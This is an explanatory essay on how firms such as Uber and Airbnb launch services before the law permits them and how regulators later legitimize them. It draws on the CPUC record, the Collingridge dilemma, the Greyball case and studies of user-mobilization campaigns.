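# Deploying Technology Before the Law Allows It, and How the Law Later Accepts It

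## What it means to deploy first and legalize later

Companies and public bodies sometimes put a technology into wide use before any law permits it, or while a law forbids it, and lawmakers, regulators or courts later accept what they did. The best-known case is ride-hailing, in which a passenger uses a phone app to order a paid ride from a driver in a private car.

Uber started in San Francisco in July 2010 as UberCab, with an app that summoned licensed limousines. On October 19 the city's transportation agency ordered the company to cease and desist, and the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that issues limousine permits, sent its own order a day later. According to VentureBeat, the agencies objected that Uber had no carrier permit, charged by the mile and collected a fee. The chief executive, Ryan Graves, told VentureBeat that the company meant to stay open. Uber dropped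 "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Flores Dewey and Rayle (2016), in *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco*, found no evidence that the state commission ever enforced its order.

The same commission now regulates Uber as a "transportation network company", a category it created for ride-hailing in 2013. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TEB-001* (2026) approved a settlement under which Uber pays $3.5 million over its drivers' vehicle inspections. Staff alleged 18,587 violations and Uber admitted to more than 1,200, but nobody disputed Uber's right to operate. The National Academies counted 49 ride-hailing statutes nationwide by the end of 2017, with only Oregon and Vermont lacking one. Mobility Lab names Oregon as the only state without even a ride-hailing insurance law, and Jefferson Public Radio (2022) reported that Oregon's insurance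 law took effect on January 1, 2022.

### The basic terms

Fait accompli deployment means putting a technology into wide use before the law permits it, so that lawmakers face an established fact. Legitimation is the later acceptance of the practice. It is de jure when it comes through a statute, court ruling or settlement, and de facto when it comes through a firm decision not to enforce the law. Barry and Pollman (2016) point out in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that a business has little reason to care which it gets, because a regulator's credible commitment not to enforce the law is as good for the business as an amendment.

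The word "credibly" matters here. California left its order against Uber unenforced for two years, but according to Flores Dewey and Rayle, this was closer to neglect than to acceptance, because the state's utilities commission had little enforcement capacity for its broad mandate and the complaints never reached its policymakers. Officials cannot be said to have accepted a practice they have not examined. Legitimation came in 2013. The California Public Utilities Commission (2013) recorded that its enforcement staff had issued $20,000 citations to Uber and two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, and had then signed settlements that let all three operate while the commission wrote rules for them. By then the service had changed, since Lyft and Sidecar had launched in 2012 with ordinary drivers who held no limousine license, and Uber had followed with UberX. The business the state accepted was therefore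 much further from a conventional limousine service than the one it had ordered to stop in 2010.

Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business whose plan relies to a significant degree on getting the law changed. This only partly overlaps with fait accompli deployment. ResponsibleOhio was a regulatory entrepreneur, but it sought to change the law before operating. It spent over $20 million on a failed ballot initiative to legalize marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. A police force that starts scanning faces without a statute deploys first, but it is not a regulatory entrepreneur because it has no business plan.

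Many deployments begin in a legal gray area, where existing law neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids a practice, or where a lawyer can argue that the law does not apply to it. A service becomes too big to ban when it gains so many users that officials consider a ban too politically damaging. In user mobilization, a company uses its product and contact lists to get those users to pressure lawmakers.

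### Legal lag, arbitrage and civil disobedience

Law often trails technology even when nobody has gambled on the delay. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) separates "end-runs", in which entrepreneurs knowingly exploit an ambiguous law, from "gaps", in which existing rules do not fit the new business. Fire inspection is its example of a gap. The rules suit something like a 500-room hotel, where full-time staff can meet the inspector, better than a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year. Cars are an older case. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, society put millions of dirty cars on the road before it started cleaning them up. Carmakers were not betting that a ban on exhaust fumes would be dropped. End-runs and gaps are harder to tell apart during a dispute, because a company attempting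 an end-run will call it a gap.

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of a deal, but not its substance, to get better treatment under the rules. Barry and Pollman distinguish it from regulatory entrepreneurship, and it differs from deploying first for the same reason. The arbitrageur profits from the rule as written and usually wants it left alone, whereas a company that has deployed against a rule needs the rule to change. Uber's first defense in 2010 was partly arbitrage. Graves argued that Uber was not a limousine company and only connected passengers with drivers the state had already licensed. Uber could not make that argument for UberX, whose drivers had no such license.

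Civil disobedience also involves openly breaking the law to get it changed, but on the usual account in political philosophy, the civil disobedient acts from conscience and accepts the punishment as part of the protest. Barry and Pollman describe regulatory entrepreneurship as driven primarily by profit. When the 2010 orders arrived, one of Uber's investors tweeted that the news "excites" him. A company may sincerely believe that the taxi laws are unjust, and may be right, but it can treat the fine as a business expense and keep the revenue.

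### The Collingridge dilemma

The order of events matters because of a problem David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

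In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds the power to intervene, all of which must hold for the argument to work. They also observe that Collingridge does not define "early" and "late" very precisely. This matters here because a company that grows fast enough can shorten the period in which control is easy.

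The assumption about knowledge doesn't fit ride-hailing well. California's regulators already had rules on licenses and vehicles for hire, and they knew what those rules were for. They were short of enforcement capacity and support from the officials above them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more broadly that the dilemma is less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, and even with nuclear power, which Collingridge thought was the worst case. They have done worse where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a broad and weakly defined capability.

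Collingridge thought societies could still control technology if they preferred technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken, and avoided decisions that they could not take in small steps. His warning signs for an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He had nuclear plants, high-rise housing and the space shuttle in mind. An app whose owner has no cars shows hardly any of those signs and should be easy to withdraw by his criteria, so something else must make it hard to remove.

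This staying power is called lock-in. People come to depend on a deployed technology, which makes it hard to remove whatever its merits. Collingridge wrote of "entrenchment", which Liebert and Schmidt explain as technologies coming to rely on one another, so that each continues on its existing path. Habits can also cause lock-in. In Collingridge's energy example, planners build power stations to meet generous forecasts, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to the forecast level. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes that by the time regulators act, some groups have a stake in keeping the technology. A driver who bought a car relying on income from an app has such a stake, whether or not the app serves the city better than taxis did. Lock-in is therefore poor evidence of merit, because removing a technology now can do far more harm than refusing it at the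 start would have done.

### How to judge a case

Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did wide use begin before permission, or against a prohibition?
2. Did later law accept the core practice?
3. Did the deployment change the law, or would the law have come anyway?

Ride-hailing was clearly in wide use before the law permitted it by 2013, but hardly in 2010, when UberCab had about 100 cars within several months of its launch. The core practice must be defined before looking at whether the law accepted it, because otherwise any part that survives can be counted as acceptance. In ride-hailing, the core practice was that drivers without a taxi or limousine license carried paying passengers, with no limit on the number of drivers and with fares set by the company. California allowed all of that, subject to minimum safety requirements.

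It is much harder to tell whether the law would have changed anyway. Pressure for reform did exist. Flores Dewey and Rayle cite a 2001 study in which only 237 of 588 test calls for a San Francisco taxi produced a cab. But they describe years of official efforts that brought only small improvements, which suggests that taxi law would not have loosened as much or as soon on its own.

Sunil Paul, an entrepreneur on the board of a nonprofit car-sharing group, wanted owners to rent their cars to strangers, but found that doing so could void their insurance. He lobbied for a bill to fix this, and California's governor signed it on September 29, 2010, three weeks before the orders against Uber in that state. Asking first could therefore work, but Paul's request was smaller than lifting the limits on who may carry passengers for money, so his success doesn't show that ride-hailing would have won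 the same way. Paul's next company, Sidecar, kept operating after regulators told it to stop.

Whether the law later accepted a technology rarely has a yes-or-no answer, and a scale of five outcomes makes cases easier to compare.

| Outcome | What becomes of the core practice |
|---|---|
| Refused | Lawmakers, regulators or courts stop it, and the ban holds |
| Restricted | It survives only in reduced form, for certain users, places or quantities |
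| Accepted on conditions | It continues at full scale in return for duties such as insurance, inspections or fees |
| Accepted as it stood | It continues with no significant new duties |
| Reopened after acceptance | A later statute, ruling or settlement withdraws or tightens an acceptance that had seemed settled |

Biber and colleagues list four choices open to a regulator: block the new business, give it a free pass, apply the old rules or write new ones. The scale classifies results rather than these choices, because new rules can cripple a business or merely tax it. Reopening is a later event that can follow any degree of acceptance. Each outcome applies to one jurisdiction at one date. California accepted ride-hailing with conditions in 2013, while Flores Dewey and Rayle reported in 2016 that Paris and Seoul had banned it outright.

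### An old gamble, and the firms that lost it

Biber and colleagues complain that writing about Uber and Airbnb ignores well over a century of new businesses upsetting old rules. Cable television went through the whole sequence from deployment to legalization. From the late 1940s, American cable operators caught broadcast signals with tall antennas and sent them by wire to paying subscribers, without permission from the programs' copyright owners. The owners sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the operators in 1968 and 1974, holding that retransmission was not a "performance" under the Copyright Act of 1909. By then millions of households had cable. In 1976 Congress rewrote the statute to bring retransmission under copyright, but gave the operators a compulsory license, which let them carry the programs for a fee set by law whether or not the owners agreed.

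Congress accepted cable television conditionally. It had been working on a new copyright act for years, so it would probably have made some rule on cable anyway. Cable's existing subscribers more likely explain why the rule gave copyright owners a fee instead of a right to refuse.

Aereo tried something very similar four decades later. It assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television over the internet, again without paying, on the theory that one antenna per viewer made every transmission private. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo was performing the programs publicly, much as a cable system does, and the company went into bankruptcy the same year. Barry and Pollman cite Aereo and Napster to show how such ventures can end. Napster, a music-sharing service with tens of millions of users, declared bankruptcy after giving up its efforts to comply with a preliminary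 injunction.

Napster's large following did not save it, perhaps because its opponents went to court. A federal judge applying a statute in a record company's lawsuit does not have to face the users in an election. In a short summary of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry give the advantage to companies that seek to change state and local law through politics instead of litigation. Before Travis Kalanick co-founded Uber, his company Scour.com went bankrupt after 33 media companies sued it for copyright infringement.

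Any estimate of how often firms succeed this way has to include these failures. Uber, Airbnb and Tesla are familiar because they survived, and a sample of survivors overstates the chance of surviving. Ten famous successes would mean a success rate of 50% if twenty firms had tried and 5% if two hundred had, and the successes alone don't show how many firms tried. Some successes are also missing from the record, because a small firm whose regulator decides to leave it alone produces neither a lawsuit nor a statute. But founders and mayors will think of the famous successes when they guess how the next case will end.

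## Entering a market before the law is settled

A founder whose business may be illegal can ask for permission, or open anyway and wait for someone to object. Barry and Pollman found that many regulatory entrepreneurs open anyway, following the maxim that it is better to beg forgiveness than to ask permission. Few of them admit to breaking the law, and they usually argue that it does not apply to them.

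### Finding a gray area, or making one

That argument is easiest to make about an old statute, because its drafters could not have foreseen the new business. Barry and Pollman point out that a company can make the argument even when the statute's literal wording forbids its conduct. In their view, "a motivated entrepreneur can often manufacture a legal gray area", and companies entering a market worry little about whether their reading of the law is correct.

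A gray area can also arise when several regulators could claim authority over the same technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalled a lawyer's advice that regulators could treat bitcoin, a virtual currency, as a currency, a commodity and a security. The lawyer expected them to fight over which of them was in charge and advised investors to go ahead in the meantime.

Ride-hailing companies argued that they were technology companies, not taxi or limousine companies. Uber made this case to the California Public Utilities Commission, which responded in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013). Uber cited a federal law that separates "information services" from telecommunications, and a California statute that bars the commission from regulating services delivered over internet protocol. It also argued that writing an app did not make it a transportation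 company, just as writing PowerMeter, software that showed households their electricity use, did not make Google an electric utility.

The commission replied that it was regulating the ride, not the app, and that how a passenger orders a car does not change the service. PowerMeter was a poor comparison because Google took no money from electricity customers, while Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed the rest to the driver. Lyft and Sidecar had argued that their passengers' payments were voluntary. In response, the commission relied on its 1965 ruling about a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink, reasoning that even free rides are "for compensation" if they bring in business.

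The companies lost the argument more than three years after Uber's launch, but the same decision created a legal category for them, so they no longer needed it. The commission did accept one part of the argument in 2013, that Uber itself, as opposed to its UberX service, was not a transportation network company. A subsidiary called Rasier-CA obtained the permit instead. In the CPUC's *Decision on Phase III.B. Tracks II and IV Issues* (2018), a draft for the full commission to vote on, one commissioner proposed reversing that finding. Rasier-CA had no employees, and Uber's own staff investigated its complaints and safety incidents.

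### The choice as a formula

Whether to launch or ask comes down to a comparison of expected values. A firm that cares only about profit should launch first if

R + pV − F > qVd

The left side is the value of launching and the right side is the value of asking.

- R is the revenue the firm collects while the law is unsettled.
- p is the chance that the law later accepts the business.
- V is what the business is worth if the law accepts it.
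- F is the penalty the firm expects, meaning the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it.
- q is the chance of approval if the firm asks first.
- d is the discount for delay. If each year of waiting costs a tenth of the value, three years leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

Suppose, for illustration, that R = 5, V = 100 and F = 10, in millions of dollars, and that p = 0.5, q = 0.4 and d = 0.73. Launching is worth 5 + 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 45, and asking is worth 0.4 × 100 × 0.73, or about 29, so the firm should launch. If F rises to 30, launching is worth 25, and the firm should ask.

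The choice reverses when F, the expected penalty, reaches about 26. If regulators penalize only one violator in four, the fine itself has to exceed 103 to have the same effect. At that rate of enforcement, even a fine of 100, the full value of the legal business, would be too small to change the choice.

Much of the advantage of launching comes from speed. The formula discounts V only on the right because it assumes that a firm that launches has the market immediately. If legal acceptance takes three years whether or not the firm launches, and the firm earns only R until then, launching is worth 5 + 36.5 − 10 = 31.5, which is only slightly more than 29.

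Deployment itself can raise p. Suppose p is 0.3 on the day the firm decides. Launching then seems to be worth 25, and the firm should ask. But if a year of operation wins over enough riders and drivers to lift p to 0.5, launching is worth 45 after all. The firm should therefore use the p it expects to create. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made the same point about Airbnb, arguing that it would be a viable global business before its opponents could organize, debate new rules, pass them and enforce them.

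It is harder to establish how much deployment raises p. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, studied 174 American cities that Uber entered between 2011 and 2015. Cities that Uber entered later were less likely to ban it (a correlation of −0.33), as one would expect if its spread elsewhere had made it more acceptable. But Uber entered big cities first, and the link was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for population, the size of the local taxi industry and other differences. Their data also record only each city's initial response, so they cannot show whether Uber's growth within a city later changed officials' minds.

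The right side of the formula can also change. If a firm waits for approval, its rivals may take the market first, making V smaller by the time the firm enters. Uber complained of this in 2013, when Lyft and Sidecar were using drivers without commercial licenses and regulators in most cities had not stopped them.

The formula also leaves out losses to anyone the firm might hurt, unless someone can make the firm pay for them. In 2013 the CPUC warned of "a real possibility" that no insurance would cover people who suffered losses in a crash during a ride arranged through Uber. A limousine's insurer might refuse to pay because the driver was using Uber's method of billing, and the commission expected Uber to reply that the limousine already had insurance.

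Firms can also ask for approval while already operating. In March 2024, Uber asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve its service for teenagers, which was already running in the state. According to Edelman's critical account, *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, Uber had known since at least January 5 that the commission's staff disapproved of the service, and it planned to keep the service running until December 23. Under that plan, Uber would keep earning money from the service for almost a year after learning of the objection.

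### Uber's entry, market by market

Uber ignored the orders of October 2010, its first test, even though they threatened it with massive fines and jail time, according to *Beyond Legal Operation* (Graves, Rizer and Kane, 2018). The state later cited Uber, which appealed. In the settlement of January 2013, Uber agreed to keep trip records, let officials inspect them, and require the carriers it worked with to meet the state's insurance rules and get permission before taking passengers onto airport property.

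Uber had entered 208 American markets by the end of 2015. If each had fined it $20,000, the amount CPUC (2012) announced, Uber would have owed about $4.2 million. Barry and Pollman cite reports from mid-2015 that Uber had lost $470 million on revenue of $410 million. The fines would have been about 1% of that revenue, a minor expense for investors already funding losses on that scale.

Uber set out a rule for entering new markets in *Principled Innovation*, a white paper that Kalanick posted in April 2013. If a competitor had operated for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat this as "tacit approval" and launch its own service with unlicensed drivers. If officials had enforced the law clearly and consistently within the 30 days, Uber would stay out. Uber promised insurance of $1 million per incident and stricter background checks than local regulators required.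 It also wrote that its rivals Lyft and Sidecar were betting that regulators could not stop them "before they have a critical mass of consumer support".

Uber's test treated an agency that was still investigating after thirty days as having consented, but thirty days is very little time for a public agency. San Francisco's regulators took about three months after Uber's launch to send their first orders, and the CPUC took nine months to write its ride-hailing rules.

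Paik and colleagues interviewed Uber managers about how the company launched in new cities. Uber treated each city as a separate startup and sent in a launch team with a "playbook" of what had worked elsewhere. The team hired local managers, spent three or four weeks recruiting drivers, switched on the app, and then used discounts and publicity stunts to find passengers. A launch usually took about eight weeks, but sometimes only four days. Uber typically launched without asking the city for permission and talked to officials afterwards, particularly if they were hostile. It entered 90% of its 208 markets between the summers of 2013 and 2015.

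The rule that Uber most often called onerous was the fingerprint check that cities required of taxi drivers. The check could take four to eight weeks after an appointment at a police station, so recruiting drivers under this rule could have taken as long as an entire launch. Uber's contractor finished its own check in two to four days, though it could not report criminal records more than seven years old. The taxi companies complained that the newcomers were competing for their customers without bearing this burden.

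Barry and Pollman argue that companies facing local laws can start where their prospects are best. The fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel, for example, stayed out of five states where the law looked unfavorable. Uber seems to have been less selective. One regional manager told Paik and colleagues that the political strength of the local taxi companies had never affected when or whether Uber entered a city. The company looked at market size and incomes, and by late 2014 it expected hostility everywhere.

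Of the 174 cities in the study, 62 banned ride-hailing soon after Uber arrived, either outright or through rules so close to taxi regulation that at least one company left. Lyft often obeyed and pulled out, but Uber stayed in many of these cities, partly because it had the money to pay penalties and appeal while it gained more customers. The 30-day rule covered only when Uber would enter a market, not whether it would leave.

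### Keeping inspectors away

A company can also reduce F by making violations harder to detect. On March 3, 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had been using a tool called Greyball to identify and deny rides to officials who were trying to catch its drivers. The people it singled out saw a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" (Fortune, 2017). BrainStation's *Uber Used Secret Tool to Identify, Deceive Authorities* quotes the Times as naming Boston, Paris, Las Vegas, Australia, China and South Korea among the places where Uber evaded the authorities. Uber had used the tool for three years, according to Vanian (2017) in *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*.

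Uber first defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people who violated its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on secret stings and people who wanted to harm drivers. Five days later, its chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that Uber would stop using the tool against officials.

In July 2022, the Guardian, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and other outlets published the Uber Files, more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017 leaked by Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist. The journalists reported that Uber had used a "kill switch" at least a dozen times to cut its office computers off from company data during raids in several countries. Uber replied that it would not make excuses for past conduct that did not fit its present values, and that nobody should have used such software to thwart legitimate regulatory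 action. Kalanick's spokesperson said that the software protected intellectual property and customers' privacy, that it deleted nothing and that Uber's lawyers had approved its use.

These methods are hard to reconcile with a company's claim that it operates in a legal gray area. A company that believes the law does not apply to it has some reason to welcome a test case, but inspectors can't bring one if they can't get a ride. Concealment also stops lowering F once it is discovered.

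### Who pays, and which government decides

Barry and Pollman name the penalty as one of the legal conditions that decide whether this strategy works. A company that faces only fines may be able to treat them as a running cost and never try to change the law. In Paris, Uber paid the fines of drivers for UberPop, a service that a new transportation law had made illegal, so the fines could hardly deter the drivers. Uber's general manager for France described telling them, "if you get fined, come to us and we'll support you".

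Prison is a different risk for executives because a company cannot serve their sentences for them. Operating an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony in some American states, punishable by prison and a criminal fine. Barry and Pollman write that this has made mobile payment companies less willing to test the limits of the licensing rules. The contrast with ride-hailing fits Wong's advice to founders. He thought moving ahead in a gray area was tactically wise partly because a company's officers risked losing little more than the time they had put in if the violations were minor, which is not the case with a felony.

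The evidence for this contrast is fairly thin. Barry and Pollman rely on a law review article and a magazine report, not on a count of payment firms that launched or held back. Elsewhere, they cite the same magazine report as saying that many financial technology companies had calculated they would do better to launch first and deal with legal questions later. So the threat of prison probably made payment firms more cautious than Uber, but it did not stop all of them from launching first. A threat of jail is also not enough by itself to stop a company. Uber ignored one in 2010, and nobody acted on it.

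State and local laws can often be changed faster than federal ones, which helps a startup that has to win before its money runs out. Getting lawmakers' attention also costs less. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, all the candidates together had raised about $35 million, whereas spending on the 2012 federal elections was about $7 billion.

Local law also spreads the risk. Suppose again that p is 0.5. If one national authority decides, the firm has an even chance of losing everything. If fifty cities decide independently, the firm wins 25 on average and has less than one chance in 500 of winning fewer than 15. Real cities watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a firm can exploit that too. When Portland, Oregon, still did not allow Uber in 2014, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several suburbs. Portland's mayor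 said that Uber had "surrounded us" and then pressed the city to allow it too. A firm would find it much harder to pressure the United States by opening in Canada and Mexico.

Firms sometimes win at the national level. Federal Express began lobbying hard in 1976 for Congress to deregulate air cargo, and Congress did so the next year. But the company's largest competitor had switched sides to support it, and Alfred Kahn, who headed the agency that regulated it, was an ally. Barry and Pollman consider that combination rare and mostly outside a company's control.

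## How growth and user support make a ban costly

When a ride-hailing company first enters a city, few people there would miss it if it were banned. A year later it may have thousands of regular riders, drivers who rely on it for income, and investors who will lose money if it closes. A service becomes too big to ban in this way, because banning it would hurt people who can vote, talk to reporters or pay for a campaign.

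Suppose that 200,000 people in a city use a ride-hailing app and 10,000 make their living from taxis. If half of the taxi workers would turn against a mayor who allowed the app, allowing it puts 5,000 votes at risk. If 2% of the app's users would turn against a mayor who banned it, a ban puts 4,000 votes at risk and is the safer choice. The company can make a ban the riskier choice by doubling its users, or by persuading 4% of them, instead of 2%, to vote against a mayor who bans it. Either change raises the number of votes a ban puts at risk to 8,000.

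The taxi industry starts with an advantage because each of its members has a lot at stake. Barry and Pollman treat taxi rules as a case where a small group gains a lot and each member of a large group loses a little. Riders had little reason to spend an evening at a council meeting over taxi licenses. Uber gave them a service they didn't want to lose and let them complain with a few taps.

Investors pay for much of the growth. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Uber cut fares by 25% and paid its drivers the difference. Investors also have a reason to fund political campaigns, because the value of their shares depends on the legal outcome. In November 2015 Airbnb, a short-term rental company then worth about $24 billion, announced plans for "clubs" of hosts and guests in 100 American cities to campaign against limits on such rentals. Its policy chief said the company would spend what it took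 to succeed.

### What makes users politically useful

Barry and Pollman name three traits that a company's user base needs: scalability, connectedness and mass appeal.

Scalability means the company can add users quickly and cheaply. An app can add 50,000 users in a summer at almost no extra cost per user, while an advertising agency cannot take on that many clients because it tailors its work to each one. The company needs to have its users before the regulator acts, which is one reason Uber launched in new cities so quickly.

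Connectedness is the company's ability to reach its users and get them to act. It depends on how often they use the product, how easily the company can send them a message, how much it knows about them and how much they care. Users' addresses are especially valuable because legislators pay more attention to their own constituents.

When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users in the state the contact details of the official involved, who normally got little public attention. Hundreds emailed him within a few days, and he worked all weekend to reply. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and several weeks later the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

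Mass appeal means having both affluent and less affluent users. Barry and Pollman cite political science research showing that American law is hard to change and is most likely to change when high earners want it to. But a struggling worker is more persuasive in a television advertisement than a banker. Uber had both groups in New York, where its users included people who would pay extra for a quick ride on a rainy night, residents of outer boroughs who had trouble finding taxis, and drivers who needed the income.

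### New York, 2015

Uber had added almost 12,000 cars to the streets in its four years in New York, nearly as many as the city's roughly 13,000 licensed yellow cabs. Mayor Bill de Blasio then proposed capping the company's growth.

At the end of June 2015, Uber offered free rides to anyone willing to protest at City Hall, and free T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined in. It ran advertisements in which drivers described being out of work or behind on the mortgage before they found Uber. The company said it would create 10,000 jobs in the city over the next year. It also accused de Blasio, who had received large donations from the taxi industry, of putting donors ahead of jobs.

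In mid-July Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app to show what it claimed service would be like under the mayor's plan. The button consistently showed users a 25-minute wait, followed by a petition to sign. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan on July 22.

The 25-minute figure was campaign material and an unreliable forecast. A cap on expansion would have left the existing cars on the road, and a real estimate would have varied by time and place. But users could not easily check the figure, and the company could show it to them when they wanted a car.

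The emails probably helped, but Uber was also buying television time, so nobody can say how much of the retreat they caused. The victory was also temporary. The Nation's *Uber Wins a Battle With New York, Now It's War* reported that the City Council had shelved the cap for months, and the council passed one in 2018.

### Proposition F

San Francisco voters decided a similar question in November 2015, when Proposition F would have tightened the city's limits on short-term rentals. Airbnb spent $8.4 million on a campaign against it, in which more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors. The measure lost by 10 points.

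Barry and Pollman describe how each side tried to influence whom the public associated with short-term rentals. Airbnb's side showed residents who rented out rooms to support elderly parents or pay for a two-year-old's childcare. Supporters of the measure responded with an advertisement about rich landlords, called "Save the Moguls", and another in which an actor explained that renting out his spare room paid for his artisanal relish business.

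Hosts and guests volunteered for Airbnb's campaign and supplied sympathetic stories, but the campaign also had the money to make sure voters heard them. Opponents of the measure ran more than 120 minutes of television advertising for every minute its supporters ran. Given that advantage, their 10-point win is weak evidence that users alone can defeat a restriction.

### Measuring the effect across the states

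Cases like these don't show whether campaigns among users generally work. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) examines this question using ride-hailing laws in all 50 states from 2012 to 2019. Between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities enacted 130 bans, so Uber and Lyft sought state laws that would override the cities. The study covers only campaigns aimed at state governments.

They measured two outcomes. One was whether a state had passed a law permitting ride-hailing. The other was how many of four user-protection rules it imposed on the legal service:

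- more insurance than the companies and the insurers had agreed on in March 2015;
- fingerprint checks on drivers;
- an extra license for drivers;
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party.

The companies opposed anything this strict. For each state and year, the researchers recorded whether the companies had asked users to sign a petition to the state government. They had done so in about 10% of cases. The researchers also recorded what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for the companies.

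A simple comparison of states with and without campaigns would be misleading, because companies campaign where they face restrictive laws. In Illinois, Uber called on its users after the legislature had passed a restrictive bill, and 25,000 people signed its petition in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill. If he had signed it, a simple comparison would have linked the campaign to a strict law that the legislature had passed before the campaign began.

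Wen and colleagues tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that makes a campaign more likely but doesn't otherwise influence ride-hailing law. They chose protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb and the ride-hailing companies met resistance in the same large cities at about the same time, but they dealt with different bills and legislative committees. The researchers first used the protests and other features of each state to predict where ride-hailing companies would campaign, and found that a protest nearly tripled the odds of a campaign. They then added the prediction errors to their main models to account for hidden conditions that might have led the companies to campaign in a particular state.

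| | Legalization | User-protection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign among users | About 4.7 times as likely | About 76% more |
| One standard deviation more lobbying | About 45% more likely | About 20% fewer |

In the coefficients behind these figures, campaigns (1.555) and lobbying (0.489) were both associated with legalization, but campaigns were also associated with stricter rules (0.563) and lobbying with laxer ones (−0.294).

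The 76% increase in strictness associated with a campaign amounted to less than one additional rule. By 2019, 49 states had legalized ride-hailing. Ten of them required the higher insurance, five required fingerprints, ten required the extra license and fourteen required the inspection. That is 39 rules in total, or about 0.8 per state.

The design also has weaknesses. Protests by Airbnb hosts may make a legislature look harder at every platform, including Uber, and so affect ride-hailing law by a second route. Wen and colleagues accept that the two industries' results may be correlated, and they make no causal claims. Their legalization models also use all 400 state-year combinations, including years after a state had legalized, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are.

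The number of people who signed a petition made no detectable difference to either outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the vote-counting in the invented city. The signature counts were unreliable, which could explain the result, but legislators may also respond more to an issue becoming public than to how many people wrote in.

### Why campaigns might bring stricter rules

Wen and colleagues tested four explanations for the link with strictness: attention, salience, compromise and users "going rogue". They found support for all except compromise.

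If campaigns work through attention, by reminding legislators that voters are watching, they should matter most to legislators who face close elections. The researchers measured closeness by how evenly the two parties divided the seats in the legislature. Campaigns were more strongly associated with both legalization and strictness where the division was more even. The evidence is fairly clear for legalization but weaker for strictness, where the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

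A campaign can also draw attention to safety, because it attracts reporters to the industry who then write about assaults and crashes. Where newspapers had published more of these stories in the previous year, campaigns did less to advance legalization and were associated with stricter rules.

Compromise cannot fully explain the stricter rules, although some states may have made one. If companies in a weak position accepted tough rules in exchange for legal status, the extra strictness should appear in the law that legalized the service. But campaigns were also associated with stricter rules passed after legalization.

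The last explanation is that users asked for things the company did not want. About 54% of the campaigns let people edit the message to their legislator. These campaigns were associated with stricter rules, while campaigns with a fixed message had no clear link to strictness. Both kinds were associated with legalization. The explanation fits a 2016 survey that Wen and colleagues cite, in which 76% of ride-hailing users called consumer insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates essential to public safety. However, the researchers never saw the messages, and the margins of error for the two kinds of campaign overlap.

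Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then declined sharply, while the number of lobbyists it hired kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the company may have learned that mobilizing users has a downside. It may also have needed fewer campaigns as more states legalized its service.

### Secure mayors banned more often

Electoral pressure also seems to have mattered in cities. Paik and colleagues asked why some cities in their study banned ride-hailing soon after Uber arrived and most did not. They expected mayors with little electoral competition to side with the local taxi companies they had known for years, and mayors who feared losing the next election to side with consumers.

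They measured competition by the number of terms a mayor had won. For a typical city, each additional term raised the chance of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 5.9). When they matched cities whose mayors had won at least three terms with otherwise similar cities, the long-serving mayors were 19 points more likely to ban the service. The interval for that estimate ran from about 1 to 40 points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

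The pattern was weaker in large cities and where unemployment was high. Under a fourth-term mayor, the model's estimated chance of a ban was 46% in a small city and 11% in a large one, and 45% where unemployment was low and 18% where it was high. Paik and colleagues suggest that large cities have more people able to organize and to challenge the taxi industry's arguments, and that mayors of cities with high unemployment had more reason to welcome driving jobs. The statistical evidence for both differences is borderline.

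Winning many terms is also an imperfect sign of weak competition. A mayor may keep winning because voters like the mayor's policies, and cities that re-elect the same person for decades may be more cautious about newcomers in general. The main models cover only 149 cities, and some of the bans were temporary. The study supports the claim that electoral competition made officials more receptive to ride-hailing, but because its data stop at each city's initial response, it doesn't support the claim that a service becomes too big to ban as its users multiply.

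### How far consumers side with platforms

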